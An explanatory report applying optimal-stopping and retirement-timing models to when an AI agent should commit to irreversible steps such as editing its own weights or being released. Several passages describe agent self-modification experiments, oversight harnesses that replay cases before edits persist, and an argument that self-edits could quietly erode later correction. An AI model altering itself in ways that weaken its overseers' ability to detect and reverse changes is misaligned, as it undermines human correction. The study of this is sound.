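# Retirement timing as a model for when an AI agent should defer an irreversible commitment

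## What do a worker choosing when to retire and an AI agent facing an irreversible step have in common?

An optimal stopping problem is the choice of when to take a one-time step when waiting has both benefits and drawbacks. A homeowner deciding which offer to accept faces one, and so does a doctor deciding whether a clinical trial has run long enough. Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the subject to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on how many observations a statistician should take before drawing a conclusion. It defines each problem by a sequence of observations whose probabilities the decision-maker knows and a reward for stopping after each one. A stopping rule can use only what has been observed so far.

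In economists' models of retirement, a worker earns a wage and chooses when to leave the job for good. An AI agent, meaning a program built on a language model that plans and acts over many steps, can face an outwardly similar choice, such as whether to overwrite part of its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) tonight or only after more tests. Its developer faces another when deciding whether to release it. Retiring, overwriting the weights and releasing the agent are all commitments, meaning steps that are impossible or very hard to undo. To defer a commitment is to hold off for now while keeping the ability to make it later.

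An outward resemblance is cheap, though. To see what would have to match underneath, it helps to work through one small problem completely.

### A two-period example

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory goes up instantly, makes one widget a year forever at no running cost, and has no resale value. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

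The expected price is $100 in every year, so the revenue from building now is worth $1,100 today, $300 more than the factory costs. Under a static rule, the firm commits as soon as the expected gain from committing now is positive, so it builds.

Suppose instead that it waits a year, looks at the price, and builds only if the price has risen. Half the time it spends $800 on a factory then worth $1,650 and gains $850. The other half of the time it builds nothing and loses nothing. Half of $850, discounted by one year, is $386. Waiting beats building by $86, and that difference is the option value: what it is worth to be able to commit later instead of deciding now. (Pindyck also speaks of the whole $386 as the value of an option, because a firm that builds today gives up an opportunity worth that much. Environmental economists use the name quasi-option value for a close relative.)

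Pindyck gives the $86 as a single figure, but it can be split into the gain from avoiding a bad investment and the cost of delay. A firm that waits a year and then builds whatever the price ends up with $273, about $27 less than if it had built today. That $27 is the cost of delay alone. A firm that waits and then decides based on the price avoids, half the time, paying $800 for a factory worth $550. After discounting, avoiding that loss is worth about $114 on average. Subtracting the cost of delay gives the $86, allowing for rounding.

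*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for learning programs that order stock and move cash between accounts, where forecasts improve while supplier deadlines pass. It proves that if the gain from better information is at least as large as the cost of delay, the program loses nothing by postponing every choice that will still be open later. If delay costs more than that, the comparison alone doesn't show whether to wait, and the program has to value each choice separately.

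The $86 depends on the firm being able to wait and decide next year. If it had to build today or never, the static rule would be correct, because the firm would have no later choice to preserve.

### States, regions and thresholds

Pindyck next varies the cost of the factory. At $642, building now and waiting are equally good. Below $642, the revenue lost by waiting outweighs the protection against a fall in price, so the firm should build at once. Above $642, it should wait. The cost is the state variable, the quantity the stopping rule depends on, and $642 is the threshold, the value at which the best choice switches between committing and deferring. Costs below the threshold make up the stopping region, where committing at once is best, and costs above it make up the continuation region, where deferring is best. The static rule sets the threshold at $1,100, so a firm that follows it builds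 too early at any cost between $642 and $1,100.

The same factory also has a threshold for q, the chance that the price rises. With the cost held at $800, building now is worth 1,000q − 200 dollars and waiting is worth about 773q dollars. The firm does better by building now only if q is above 0.88, whereas under the static rule it would build at any q above 0.2. A firm that puts the chance of a rise at 60 percent expects to gain $400 by building today, but it should still wait, because waiting is worth $464.

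A probability like q can change as evidence comes in, and statisticians call the updated value a posterior. In the AI cases, the relevant posterior is the probability that a step is safe, given the evidence so far.

Cox (2019), in lecture notes also titled *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, gives the general form. Let f(x) be the payoff from stopping in state x, and V(x) the value of behaving as well as possible from x onward. Then

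V(x) = max{ f(x), expected V at the next state }.

The stopping region is the set of states where V(x) = f(x), and the continuation region is the set where V(x) > f(x). The best rule is to stop as soon as the state enters the stopping region.

These definitions do not guarantee a threshold; whether there is one depends on the particular problem. In Cox's opening example, a number moves up or down by one at random, and the payoff from stopping can be any function of that number. Stopping is best exactly where the payoff touches the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. A payoff with two peaks can touch that curve at both peaks but not between them, so it can be best to stop at a low value and wait at a somewhat higher one. The rule "commit once the number is high enough" would then be wrong.

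So far, the firm that waits has risked only some revenue, but it could also lose the opportunity itself. Pindyck mentions a rival entering a market with room for only one firm. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that such an event occurs. If the chance of losing the factory opportunity during the year is p, waiting is worth (1 − p) times $386, which beats building now only if p is below about 22 percent. In retirement models, the event is usually death. Ashraf and Salisbury (2025), in *Bifurcation in Optimal Retirement*, have the hazard rate rise with age along the Gompertz curve, a standard formula for mortality. With their parameters, the rate is roughly 0.9 percent a year at 65 and 7 percent at 85.

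### The worker's step and the agent's

*Saving and investing for early retirement* (Farhi and Panageas, 2007) models a worker who earns a constant wage, decides how much to spend and how to invest, and can retire permanently at any time. Retiring ends the wage but immediately raises well-being through extra leisure. The worker's optimal choice is to retire once wealth reaches a threshold. *Wealth Effects with Endogenous Retirement* (Grochulski and Zhang, 2019) uses a simpler version of the model and puts this threshold at close to sixteen times annual income.

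Real pension plans show the option value more crudely. Stock and Wise (1990), in *Pensions, the Option Value of Work, and Retirement*, studied salesmen at a large American firm. Their representative employee would get a pension of about $3,300 a year if he left at 54. If he stayed until 55, he would get about $9,500 a year up to age 65 and about $6,300 after that. Retiring at 54 therefore gives up the chance of the larger pension. In their model, the worker compares retiring now with the best of the later dates, and repeats the comparison each year using new information about wages.

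There is now a working example involving self-modification. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model with 27 billion parameters that did household tasks in a text simulation. The agent wasted many of its turns because its replies hit the length limit before naming an action. Between stretches of work, it read its own record, edited one block of its weights, and ran the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks. It could run up to 20 rounds of these comparisons, then request one confirmation run on 256 reserved tasks before keeping or withdrawing the edit.

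Over four sessions the agent kept only one edit, which raised its completion rate on new tasks from 41.6 to 45.2 percent. In the fourth session its small practice tests looked good, but the reserved tasks showed no improvement, and the agent withdrew.

This has the basic structure of a stopping problem because after each test the agent can commit, give up, or use more resources on another test. The researchers told the agent to keep an edit if the fault it targeted had clearly shrunk and task completion had not clearly fallen. That is a sensible statistical test, but nobody derived it by weighing the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks.

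Another check before committing can be very useful. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that replays past cases before letting an agent's proposed change to its own behaviour persist. Of 383 changes that the system rejected on replay, 211 repaired the failure that had prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. A rule that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Each replay covered at most two protected cases, so the true number could well be higher.

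For deployment, consider the case of a developer that has finished training a model and can publish its weights for anyone to download. The closest match in the stopping literature is an exercise in Ferguson's text, in which a typed manuscript contains an unknown number of misprints. Each proofreading costs money and catches some of them, and every misprint that reaches the printer costs more. The problem is to decide when to stop proofreading. Ferguson notes that it can be restated as when to stop testing software for bugs and put it on the market. The exercise assumes that the decision-maker knows how likely each number of misprints is, and that every missed one costs the same. Both assumptions seem optimistic for a new AI model.

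Set side by side, the decisions look like this.

| | Retirement | Self-modification | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is given up | The wage, and the chance to retire later on better terms | A version whose behaviour is known, and the chance to choose after more tests | The chance to find and fix flaws before anyone relies on the model |
| What is gained | Leisure | Better work from the next task onward | Use of the model, and revenue |
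| What is hard to undo | Leaving a job that will not be offered again at the old wage | Actions taken with the new weights, and changes to how the agent judges later changes | Copies already downloaded, and harm already done |
| What may happen while waiting | Savings grow or shrink, news about wages arrives, the worker dies | Tests turn up problems, the old fault goes on costing | Testers find flaws, a rival releases first, users go without |

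The row on what is hard to undo needs the most care because none of the three steps is strictly irreversible. Retirees sometimes go back to work, and Farhi and Panageas note that allowing this at a lower wage would not change their main predictions. The kind of edit Fan and colleagues describe is a few lines of code that someone can inspect and remove. But in their set-up, all the agent's reasoning in the next session runs on the edited weights, so an edit that harmed the agent's judgement would also make it less able to notice the problem.

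*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) generalizes this point, arguing that an agent that can alter how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may keep performing well in the short run while later correction becomes less effective. If that is right, self-modification is irreversible mostly because the agent and its overseer may both be unable to tell that the old weights should be restored. An overseer is a person or institution that can approve, block or correct an AI agent's actions. No overseer took part in the decisions in the household experiment.

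No published work appears to compare the retirement model with an AI agent's decision, so the comparison has to draw on separate literatures. Economists supply the retirement models and the theory of irreversible investment, while computer scientists work on related questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong. It discusses the risk of early, confident and irreversible mistakes, and when an agent should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. Applying findings about a worker's savings to an agent's edits is an inference, and it can be wrong even if the results in both fields are sound.

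How far the inference holds depends on whether a single threshold separates the states in which the AI agent should commit from those in which it should defer, and if so, which variable that threshold is in.

A related problem gives some reason to hope for a threshold rule. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that is stuck on a task and can either keep searching for the answer or ask a human for a fee. The best policy depends only on the number of failed searches. In the worked example, the agent asks at once when the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failures when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The comparison is limited, though, because an unsafe edit or release may be impossible to undo, whereas an unnecessary question wastes some of a person's time.

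Choosing the variable that governs timing is harder. For a worker it is wealth, a single number that is easy to check and that also pays for the retirement. An agent has no obvious equivalent. Candidates include the posterior probability that a step is safe, the expected number of undetected flaws, and the reliability of the overseer, but the agent can't save up and spend any of these.

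## How does a retirement model produce a wealth threshold?

The wealth threshold entered retirement theory when economists stopped assuming that workers can freely adjust their hours. Bodie, Merton and Samuelson (1992), in *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model*, found that being able to vary how much they work leads people to take more risk with their investments. In their model, spending rises in a straight line with wealth, with no threshold. But many jobs are only available full-time. Bodie and colleagues conceded that free adjustment of hours was "a far cry from the workings of actual labor markets", and listed retirement as a stopping problem among their research aims. Farhi and Panageas later solved that problem with a formula.

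### The worker's problem

Let y be the worker's constant wage, c her spending and π the number of dollars she holds in stocks, which have average return μ and volatility σ. The rest of her savings sit in a safe asset that pays interest at rate r. While she works, her wealth W changes over a short time dt by

dW = rW dt + π(μ − r) dt + πσ dB + (y − c) dt,

where dB is the random shock to stock prices. When she retires, y drops out of the equation for good. She can borrow against future wages, so her wealth can be negative while she works. She lives forever, though the rate β at which she discounts the future can include a constant hazard rate of death.

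Farhi and Panageas start from a general formula for her well-being that combines spending and leisure. Because leisure takes only two values, the formula simplifies so that spending c gives her c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) while she works, and R^γ times that once she has retired. The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. At γ = 3, doubling her spending cuts the value of one more dollar to an eighth. R is the ratio of her spending just after retirement to her spending just before, which economists can observe.

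When γ is above 1, R is below 1, so spending drops at retirement. If γ = 3 and spending halves, a retiree who spends $10,000 a year is as well off as a worker who spends about $28,000. These values imply a strong taste for leisure, and the wealth threshold depends heavily on that taste.

### Where two curves touch

After the worker retires, her best possible well-being depends only on her wealth W, which gives a curve V(W). Let J(W) be the corresponding curve for someone who is still working and can choose when to stop. The threshold W* has to satisfy two conditions.

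Value matching requires J(W*) = V(W*), because retiring and staying on are equally good at the threshold.

Smooth pasting also requires the slopes to be equal at the threshold, J′(W*) = V′(W*), so that the curves touch without crossing. If J were steeper, it would lie below V just to the left of W*, and she should have retired earlier. If J were flatter, the combined curve would bend upwards at W*, so she would gain more from a small rise in wealth than she would lose from an equal fall. Stock prices move enough in a short time for that asymmetry to outweigh the loss from a short delay, so she should wait.

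Grochulski and Zhang turn this into a procedure. They start at zero wealth with a guess for the slope of J and trace the resulting curve. If the guess is too low, the curve crosses V. They raise the guess until the curve just touches V, and the wealth at that point is the threshold.

One special case of their model needs only a few lines of algebra. Well-being is the logarithm of spending, retirement adds a constant ψ to it, and all savings sit in a single risky asset whose average growth rate equals the worker's discount rate r. In this case a retiree spends rW a year, and

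rV(W) = ln(rW) + ψ − σ²/(2r).

The slope of V at the threshold is 1/(rW*). By smooth pasting, J has the same slope there. A worker with logarithmic well-being spends the reciprocal of that slope, which is rW*, so she spends the average return on her wealth and saves her whole wage. The saving is worth y times the slope. J is a straight line in this case, so there is no further term for risk, and at the threshold

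rJ(W*) = ln(rW*) + y/(rW*).

Value matching then gives y/(rW*) = ψ − σ²/(2r), or W* = y/(rψ − σ²/2). The worker retires when the value of another year's wages has fallen to the value of a year's leisure, less a penalty for living off a risky asset. With the other three parameters set to their values in the paper's main calibration (r = 5 percent, ψ = 1.28, σ = 4.4 percent), the threshold is 15.9 years of income. Grochulski and Zhang warn against relying on this case, because nobody would choose a risky asset that pays no more than a safe one, but it does show how the two conditions determine the threshold.

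### Why the marginal value of wealth is easier to follow

Once the worker can also choose between stocks and the safe asset, wealth becomes awkward to use as a state variable, because how it changes depends on her spending and investments. These depend in turn on when she plans to retire.

Karatzas and Wang (2000), in *Utility Maximization with Discretionary Stopping*, found a way round this for an investor who decides when to leave the stock market. Farhi and Panageas extended it to a worker with a wage. The trick is to follow Z = J′(W), the value to the worker of one more dollar. Since she can trade stocks freely, she can shift spending power between good and bad market outcomes. She does this until a dollar's value to her, relative to its market price, is the same in all of them. From then on, market prices alone determine how Z moves:

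dZ/Z = (β − r) dt − κ dB.

Here κ = (μ − r)/σ is the Sharpe ratio, the extra return on stocks per unit of risk. The worker controls nothing in this equation, so the only choice is when to stop. Karatzas and Wang replace one complicated problem with a family of pure stopping problems, one for each starting value of Z. The method does not always produce a best strategy. In one of their examples, an investor with a moderate amount of capital can get ever closer to the ideal result by taking bolder gambles, but no strategy achieves it. Farhi and Panageas prove that their retirement problem does have a solution.

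The worker retires when Z falls to a certain level. Z is lower when she is richer, because an extra dollar then means less to her, so she retires when her wealth rises to the corresponding threshold.

In *A Unified Approach to Retirement and Consumption-Portfolio Choice*, Jeon and Koo (2021) explain why there is only one such level for a broad class of preferences. They define the current benefit of work, in dollars, as the wage minus the money value of the leisure given up. Their main assumption is that at any given Z, a retiree gets more well-being from current spending and leisure than a worker does. This means the benefit of work always rises with Z, so it can change sign only once, which leads to a single threshold. The benefit must also be negative for a rich enough worker, since otherwise she would never retire. Other models can have more than one boundary.

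### An option whose strike price is a lifetime of wages

An American option is the right to make a fixed exchange at any time the holder chooses. Its strike price is what the holder pays to use it. Farhi and Panageas show that the right to retire has this form. The strike price is y/r, the present value of all the wages the worker would earn if she never stopped, and in return she gets leisure. In dollars, the payoff from retiring with wealth W is

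[γ/(γ − 1)] × [(1 − R)/R] × W − y/r.

The first part is the money value of leisure. It grows in proportion to wealth because a richer person would pay more for the same free time.

Solving the stopping problem gives the threshold:

W* = [(x − 1)R] / [(1 + xγ/(1 − γ))(R − 1)] × y/r,

where x = ½{1 − 2(β − r)/κ² − √[(1 − 2(β − r)/κ²)² + 8β/κ²]}.

The threshold is proportional to income, so it can be expressed in years of income. The following example, which is not in the paper, puts round numbers into the formula. Suppose the interest rate and the discount rate are both 3 percent, the Sharpe ratio is 0.3, γ is 3, and spending halves at retirement. Then x is −0.457 and the strike price, y/r, is 33.3 years of income. The fraction multiplying y/r is 0.864, so the worker retires when her wealth reaches 28.8 years of income.

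With these numbers, leisure is worth 1.5 times her wealth. The payoff from retiring is therefore zero when her wealth equals 22.2 years of income, and a worker who followed the static rule for this option would retire then. The best threshold is 30 percent higher. At that threshold, the payoff is almost ten years of income.

If the worker had to choose today between retiring at once and working forever, she would retire with any wealth above 18.2 years of income. This static break-even differs from 22.2 because the payoff formula compares a retiree and a permanent worker who value an extra dollar equally but have different wealth. Relative to 18.2, the option to choose later raises the threshold by 58 percent.

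The gap between 18.2 and 22.2 would be the same without uncertainty. With no stock market, a worker whose wealth equals 20 years of income would rather retire now than never, but she would do better still to work another seven and a half years and retire with 22.2. The rest of the gap, from 22.2 to 28.8, comes from market risk, because she can respond to a crash by working longer if she still has her job, but only by spending less once she has retired.

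This explains why better investment opportunities raise the threshold. The Sharpe ratio is also the volatility of Z, and holders of an option generally wait longer to use it when the underlying quantity is more volatile. The other figures in the example stay as they were:

| Sharpe ratio | Threshold, in years of income | Excess over 22.2 | Average years to reach it from zero savings |
|---|---|---|---|
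| 0.2 | 27.2 | 22% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 28.8 | 30% | 37 |
| 0.4 | 30.0 | 35% | 22 |

With better investments, the worker sets a higher wealth threshold but reaches it, and retires, much sooner.

Just before she retires, she keeps working only because she can't get the job back once she leaves. She spends 2.3 times her income at that point, and by Jeon and Koo's measure the current benefit of work is about minus 0.7 years of income per year. If she could always return at the old wage, then on the same numbers she would stop working whenever her savings exceeded about one year of income. Farhi and Panageas expect that thresholds would be significantly lower even if retirees could return only at a lower wage, though they do not solve that case.

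The threshold in the example depends heavily on how much spending falls at retirement. It is 28.8 years of income if spending falls by half, but 67 if it falls by 30 percent. Farhi and Panageas cite an estimate by Aguiar and Hurst that spending falls by only 17 percent, which would put the threshold at about 141. They point out that such estimates mostly concern food, which people are unlikely to cut by much, so they also try drops of 30 to 50 percent. Assuming an infinite working life also inflates the results, as Grochulski and Zhang say of their own figure of sixteen years. *Optimal Consumption and Portfolio Selection with Early Retirement Option* (Yang and Koo, 2018) shows that with a compulsory retirement date, the threshold falls as the date approaches. The example is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone should save. It is more reliable in showing that an irreversible choice and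 a risky market put the best threshold above the static one.

### What the option changes before retirement

Choi and Shim (2006), in *Disutility, Optimal Retirement, and Portfolio Selection*, independently reached the same broad conclusions with a model in which work brings income but directly lowers well-being. Their worker also retires once her wealth rises above a critical level. Until then, she spends less and invests more in risky assets than she would if she could never retire.

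She spends less because each dollar saved pays for later spending and also brings retirement closer. In the example, a worker just below the threshold spends 7 percent less than someone with the same wealth and wage who can never retire.

Her spending also responds less to changes in wealth as she gets closer to retiring. With no savings, an extra dollar raises her annual spending by 3.8 cents. Halfway to the threshold the figure is 3.4 cents, and just below the threshold it is 3.0 cents. An unexpected gain brings her retirement forward, so part of the gain replaces wages she will no longer earn. A loss postpones retirement, and the extra wages make up for some of the loss. Once she retires, she can no longer offset gains and losses by changing her retirement date, so the figure jumps to 4.0 cents, the same as for someone who can never retire.

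Grochulski and Zhang use this pattern to explain why American households' spending responds so weakly to changes in their wealth. Using data from 1958 to 2018, they estimate that spending changes by 2.4 cents for each dollar change in wealth, about half of what a simple model without retirement predicts. In their calibrated model, the response falls from almost 3 cents to a little below 2 as wealth grows, then jumps to 5 at retirement. Because they chose the value of leisure to match the 2.4-cent average, the match is not independent evidence for the model. It shows that the retirement option is large enough to account for the weak response, but other explanations remain possible, such as wealth tied up in houses and pension accounts.

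The same cushion makes stocks more attractive. Just below the threshold in the example, the worker holds 25 percent more in stocks than an equally wealthy person who can never retire. When she retires, she sells well over half of them. Farhi and Panageas note that few researchers have tested whether retirees suddenly cut their stockholdings in this way.

The option to retire early can reverse the familiar advice to put a smaller share of savings into stocks as those savings grow. In the model of Bodie and colleagues, that advice holds for a person with a steady wage, because the wage works like a safe bond and becomes a smaller part of her total resources as she saves. In Farhi and Panageas's model, growing savings also make early retirement more likely, which pushes the share in stocks up. Near the threshold, this second effect can outweigh the first, so that the share rises with savings.

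To see whether this matters in practice, Farhi and Panageas ran a version of the model with compulsory retirement at 65 on actual stock returns from 1989 onwards. Their simulated worker was 48 at the start and came close to being able to retire in 1999. With γ = 4 and a 30 percent drop in spending at retirement, she raised her share of stocks from 58 to 62 percent between 1995 and 1999, then cut it to roughly 50 percent by early 2003. Over the same years, average stock holdings in a sample of American workplace pension accounts rose from 46 to 53 percent, then fell to 40 percent. The model offers a rational explanation for buying in a boom and selling after a crash, which can look like herd behaviour. The comparison is loose because it sets one carefully chosen worker near retirement against an average over many accounts, and Farhi and Panageas present it only as an illustration.

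They draw a similar lesson from spending at retirement. In this model, people who value leisure highly retire with less saved and accept a larger drop in spending. Economists have often taken that pattern as a sign that people failed to prepare. But the drop depends on how the model combines leisure and spending. Jeon and Koo point out that some retirement models, including Choi and Shim's, have no sudden change in spending because they use different formulas for well-being. All of these models still have a wealth threshold.

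## Why do some workers retire at once, some never, and some not care which?

In the models so far, everyone still working is aiming for the same wealth threshold, though they may die before reaching it. Ashraf and Salisbury removed the stock market and let the hazard rate of death rise with age. In their model, some 30-year-olds retire at once, some save in order to retire, and some plan to work until they die. At one level of savings, saving to retire and working until death are equally good plans.

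### A worker with no stocks and no pension

The worker earns 1 unit a year, so her wealth W is measured in years of income. Her savings earn a safe 2.5 percent, and she discounts the future at the same rate. She can't borrow, has no heirs to save for, and will get no pension. Her only uncertainty is when she will die, and she knows the odds of dying at every age. Nothing that happens while she is alive can give her a reason to change her plan.

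With the paper's main parameters, a worker who spends c has well-being of −1/c while she works and −1/(6.49c) once she has retired. So a dollar spent in retirement is worth as much to her as $6.49 spent while working. But retiring with no savings is infinitely bad, because she has no pension to live on.

As before, J is her best possible well-being while she works and V her best once retired, but both now depend on her age as well as her wealth. They satisfy

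(ρ + λ)J = J_t + (1 + rW)J_W − 2√J_W while she works, and

(ρ + λ)V = V_t + rW V_W − 2R√V_W once she has retired.

Here ρ is the discount rate, r the interest rate and λ the hazard rate of death at her current age. The subscripts t and W show how fast well-being changes with time and with wealth. R, the ratio of spending after retirement to spending before, is 0.39 here. The last term in each equation is the benefit of spending the best amount, minus the value of the savings she uses up. Retirement removes her wage of 1 and makes the last term less negative.

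The retired equation is easy to solve because, without a pension, a retiree with twice the wealth spends twice as much at every age. Ashraf and Salisbury solved the working equation on a computer, backwards from age 110. At each step they compared J with V to see whether retiring at once was better. They found that a 30-year-old should retire immediately if her wealth is at least 9.89 times her annual income.

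That figure can be checked by hand, though the paper doesn't do so. At the threshold, J and V have the same value and the same slopes, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

J_W = 2(1 − R)√J_W.

The left side is the value of another year's wage, and the right side is the value of a year's leisure. Whatever her age, she spends 82 percent of her wage just before retiring and 32 percent of it just after. By the solution for retirees, a 30-year-old retiree spends 3.27 percent of her wealth a year. Her threshold for retiring is therefore 9.89 years of income, because 3.27 percent of that is about 32 percent of her wage. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 7.4 years of income at 55 and 6.0 at 65. Older workers need less because they have fewer years to pay for.

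### Two plans that tie

A 30-year-old with less than 9.89 years of income keeps working. If she has more than about half a year's income, she saves until she reaches the retirement threshold for her age. With less than that, she slowly spends what she has and never retires. The half-year figure is from Ashraf (2023), *Voluntary Retirement and Optimal Consumption in a Stochastic Mortality Environment*, the thesis from which the paper comes.

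Solving the equations directly, without the thesis's numerical grid, puts the line nearer a quarter of a year's income. This is a new calculation, and so are the figures for the two plans that tie there:

| | Save in order to retire | Never retire |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at age 30 | 84 percent of her wage | 102 percent of her wage |
| Savings at age 57 | Almost 7 years of income | Nothing |
| Afterwards | Retires before 58 and lives on about a third of her old wage | Works and spends her wage until she dies |

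If she planned to retire at 80, she would be worse off than under either plan, a loss equivalent to losing 1.5 percent of her spending for life. She would have to save for decades, and under this mortality curve about a third of 30-year-olds die before 80. Her well-being therefore peaks at a planned retirement age in the late fifties and again at "never", and dips slightly in between.

The wealth at which aiming to retire and planning never to retire are equally good changes with age, and these combinations of age and wealth form an indifference curve. Only a worker exactly on the curve is indifferent between the two plans. A worker above the retirement threshold retires now, one between the threshold and the curve saves in order to retire, and one below the curve plans never to retire.

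A worker on the indifference curve is choosing between two equally good plans that differ by decades of work. A worker at the retirement threshold is also indifferent, but only between retiring today and retiring a moment later, which are nearly the same plan.

Ashraf and Salisbury go further and say that a worker on the curve need not choose yet between saving for retirement and never retiring. They traced the path of wealth backwards from a range of retirement ages and found that the paths merged into a single curve. They conclude that a worker who starts on it can spend just enough to stay on it. At any later age she can let her wealth rise slightly above the curve and then save for retirement, or let it fall slightly below and never retire. They report that all these choices give the same well-being. She can reach many combinations of age and wealth only by following the curve for a while.

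However, staying on the curve probably leaves a worker slightly worse off. This is an inference from their equations. If she follows the curve for ten years and then begins to save, she has to cut her spending abruptly while she is still working. She would do better to keep the same retirement date and spread the cut over all her working years. At age 30, the loss is about 1 percent of a year's wage for each year she puts off the choice, which a numerical method could easily miss. If this is right, she is indifferent about which plan to start but slightly better off starting it sooner.

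### Skiba points

Ties of this sort are familiar in optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. The standard example is a shallow lake polluted with phosphorus from farms and towns. Phosphorus on the lake bed re-enters the water at a rate that rises steeply over a middle range of concentrations, so the lake can settle into either a clear state or a murky one. A manager has to weigh the value of clean water against that of discharging waste. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023) describes a Skiba point as a starting concentration with two best strategies, one leading to each state. The value function, which gives the best achievable result from each starting point, has a kink there.

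Ashraf and Salisbury don't use the term, but their indifference curve fits the definition once age is added to the state. The kink also appears, since where workers are indifferent, an extra dollar is worth about 1.4 units of well-being to one who is saving for retirement and a little under 1 to one who has given up on it.

The comparison supports two of the points above. The first is that the tie should hold on a curve, not over an area. *Skiba points for small discount rates* (2006) shows that, for a class of economic problems, the sets of Skiba points are locally smooth manifolds, which would normally be curves in a problem with two state variables. The second is about staying on the curve. In the lake example, both best strategies lead away from the Skiba point.

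Skiba points also occur when the decision-maker chooses the timing of a one-time step. *Delaying Product Introduction* (2018) studies an established firm that can introduce a new product at a time it chooses. In one of the paper's three scenarios, the firm delays and meanwhile reduces its capacity to make the old product. At some starting points, the firm is indifferent between two of the scenarios. So this indifference is not unique to retirement or to a strong taste for leisure.

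### How much the split depends on the set-up

The model's least certain number is 6.49, which measures the pleasure of retirement. Ashraf and Salisbury chose it so that a 30-year-old with one year's income saved would retire between 55 and 65 with 7 to 12 years of income saved, a range based on advice from the investment company Fidelity. They found that only values between about 6.25 and 6.50 agreed reasonably well with these targets.

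Ashraf's thesis shows that a small change in the parameter at the edge of that range can reverse a worker's plan. It compares the model's path of wealth with Fidelity's savings targets at eight ages between 30 and 67. The mean squared error is 2.69 when the parameter is 6.25 and 31.29 when it is 6.24. This change of less than 0.2 percent moves the indifference curve past a worker with one year's income, and she switches from saving for retirement to never retiring. An economist fitting this model to data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same worker from almost identical estimates.

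A worker's behaviour changes sharply at the curve, but she loses very little by picking the wrong plan near it, because the two plans are almost equally good there. For example, a 30-year-old with no savings should never retire. If she saves and retires just before 59 instead, her loss is less than half a percent of her spending, by the same direct calculation.

The computation is also open to doubt. Ashraf and Salisbury did not prove a verification theorem, which would establish that a smooth solution of their equations is the best plan. They relied on numerical results, which stayed the same on a coarser grid. But they had to cap life at 110 to keep the method stable at low wealth, and they say their realistic parameter values lie at the limits of its stability. The gap between half a year's income and a quarter suggests that where the curve lies is less certain than whether it exists.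 The retirement threshold is more reliable, because the calculation by hand reproduces it.

The model's lack of a pension matters more than any of this. Without a pension, retiring with no savings is unbearable, so poor workers must choose between saving for decades and not saving at all. Ashraf and Salisbury say that with a pension the split would probably not be apparent. Most workers in rich countries can expect some pension, so the model describes them poorly. It is more useful as a clean example of how a small difference in circumstances can lead to opposite plans.

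### When work is worth more than retirement

Other models have a different reason why some workers never retire. *Impact of Income and Leisure on Optimal Portfolio, Consumption, Retirement Decisions* (Gang and Shin, 2024) uses a formula for well-being that makes extra leisure worth a fixed sum of money, however rich the worker is. She never retires if her wage exceeds a certain level, which depends on how much more leisure retirement brings and how much she cares about it. Saving more doesn't change that level. In Farhi and Panageas's model, by contrast, leisure becomes more valuable as wealth grows, so a rich enough worker always wants to retire.

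In the model from *Retirement Planning with Borrowing Constraints and Income Support* (Gang, Park and Shin, 2026), retirement can make life worse, as it may for people who leave work in poor health. The worker can hold stocks, earns a wage Y₁, and gets a pension Y₂ after retiring. She also gets support in kind, such as housing or healthcare, worth L in spending. It adds to her standard of living, but she can't invest it or use it to repay debts. A retiree who spends c is as well off as a worker who spends κ(c + L), where κ measures the quality of life in retirement.

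If κ is above 1, retirement improves life, and the worker retires when her wealth reaches a single threshold. In the paper's example, she earns 1 a year and the threshold is 120.02. That is about 120 years of income, an unrealistic target, but the example shows the single-threshold structure.

If κ is below 1, retirement makes each unit of living standard worth less. Then Gang and colleagues prove that working forever is best whenever

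Y₁ − Y₂ ≥ κL.

When κ is below 1, a worker can do at least as well as any retiree, because she can copy the retiree's spending and spend her extra pay, Y₁ − Y₂, on top. That gives her at least c + κL, which κ(c + L) can't exceed.

If support is more generous than that, retirement may be worthwhile for some workers, but never for the richest. In the second example, the wage is 1.30, the pension is 0.15, the support is 1.80 and κ is 0.86. The worker should retire if her wealth is between 10.98 and 20.20, or about 8.4 to 15.5 years of income, because the support is then large compared with her own spending. If she has less, she needs the wage and the ability to borrow against it. If she has more, the support is too small compared with her spending to make up for the 14 percent loss in the value of everything she buys.

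A worker who has been saving therefore retires when her wealth rises to 10.98, while one who starts out rich retires when her wealth falls to 20.20. Both cut their stockholdings on the day they retire, the saver from 30.19 to 20.64 and the rich worker from 32.64 to 27.91.

The support in this example is larger than the wage, which seems unrealistically generous for a government. Gang and colleagues give another example, with support of 0.9 and a wage of 1, in which retirement is still best only within a bounded range of wealth. But the upper limit of that range depends on retirement making life worse. As κ rises towards 1, the upper limit goes to infinity and the single threshold returns.

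Even so, the example shows that a simple threshold rule can fail for retirement, as it did in Cox's opening example. A worker with wealth of 50 who followed the rule would retire when she should keep working. Gang and colleagues do not determine how much a worker would lose by following such a rule.

### Why a short-run loss from working is not enough

Gang and colleagues show that a worker cannot decide whether to retire just by comparing retiring now with working a little longer and then retiring. Retiring now is the better of these two options at every wealth level where she should retire (leaving aside the post-retirement borrowing limit itself), but also at many where she should not.

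The paper's formula for the short-run gain from working shows how far off the test is in the second example. The figures for the test were calculated for this report and don't appear in the paper.

| Wealth | Short-run test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to 10.98 | Retire | Keep working |
| 10.98 to 20.20 | Retire | Retire |
| 20.20 to 30.0 | Retire | Keep working |
| Above 30.0 | Keep working | Keep working |

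(The worker may not retire with wealth below −2.5, because retirees can borrow less.)

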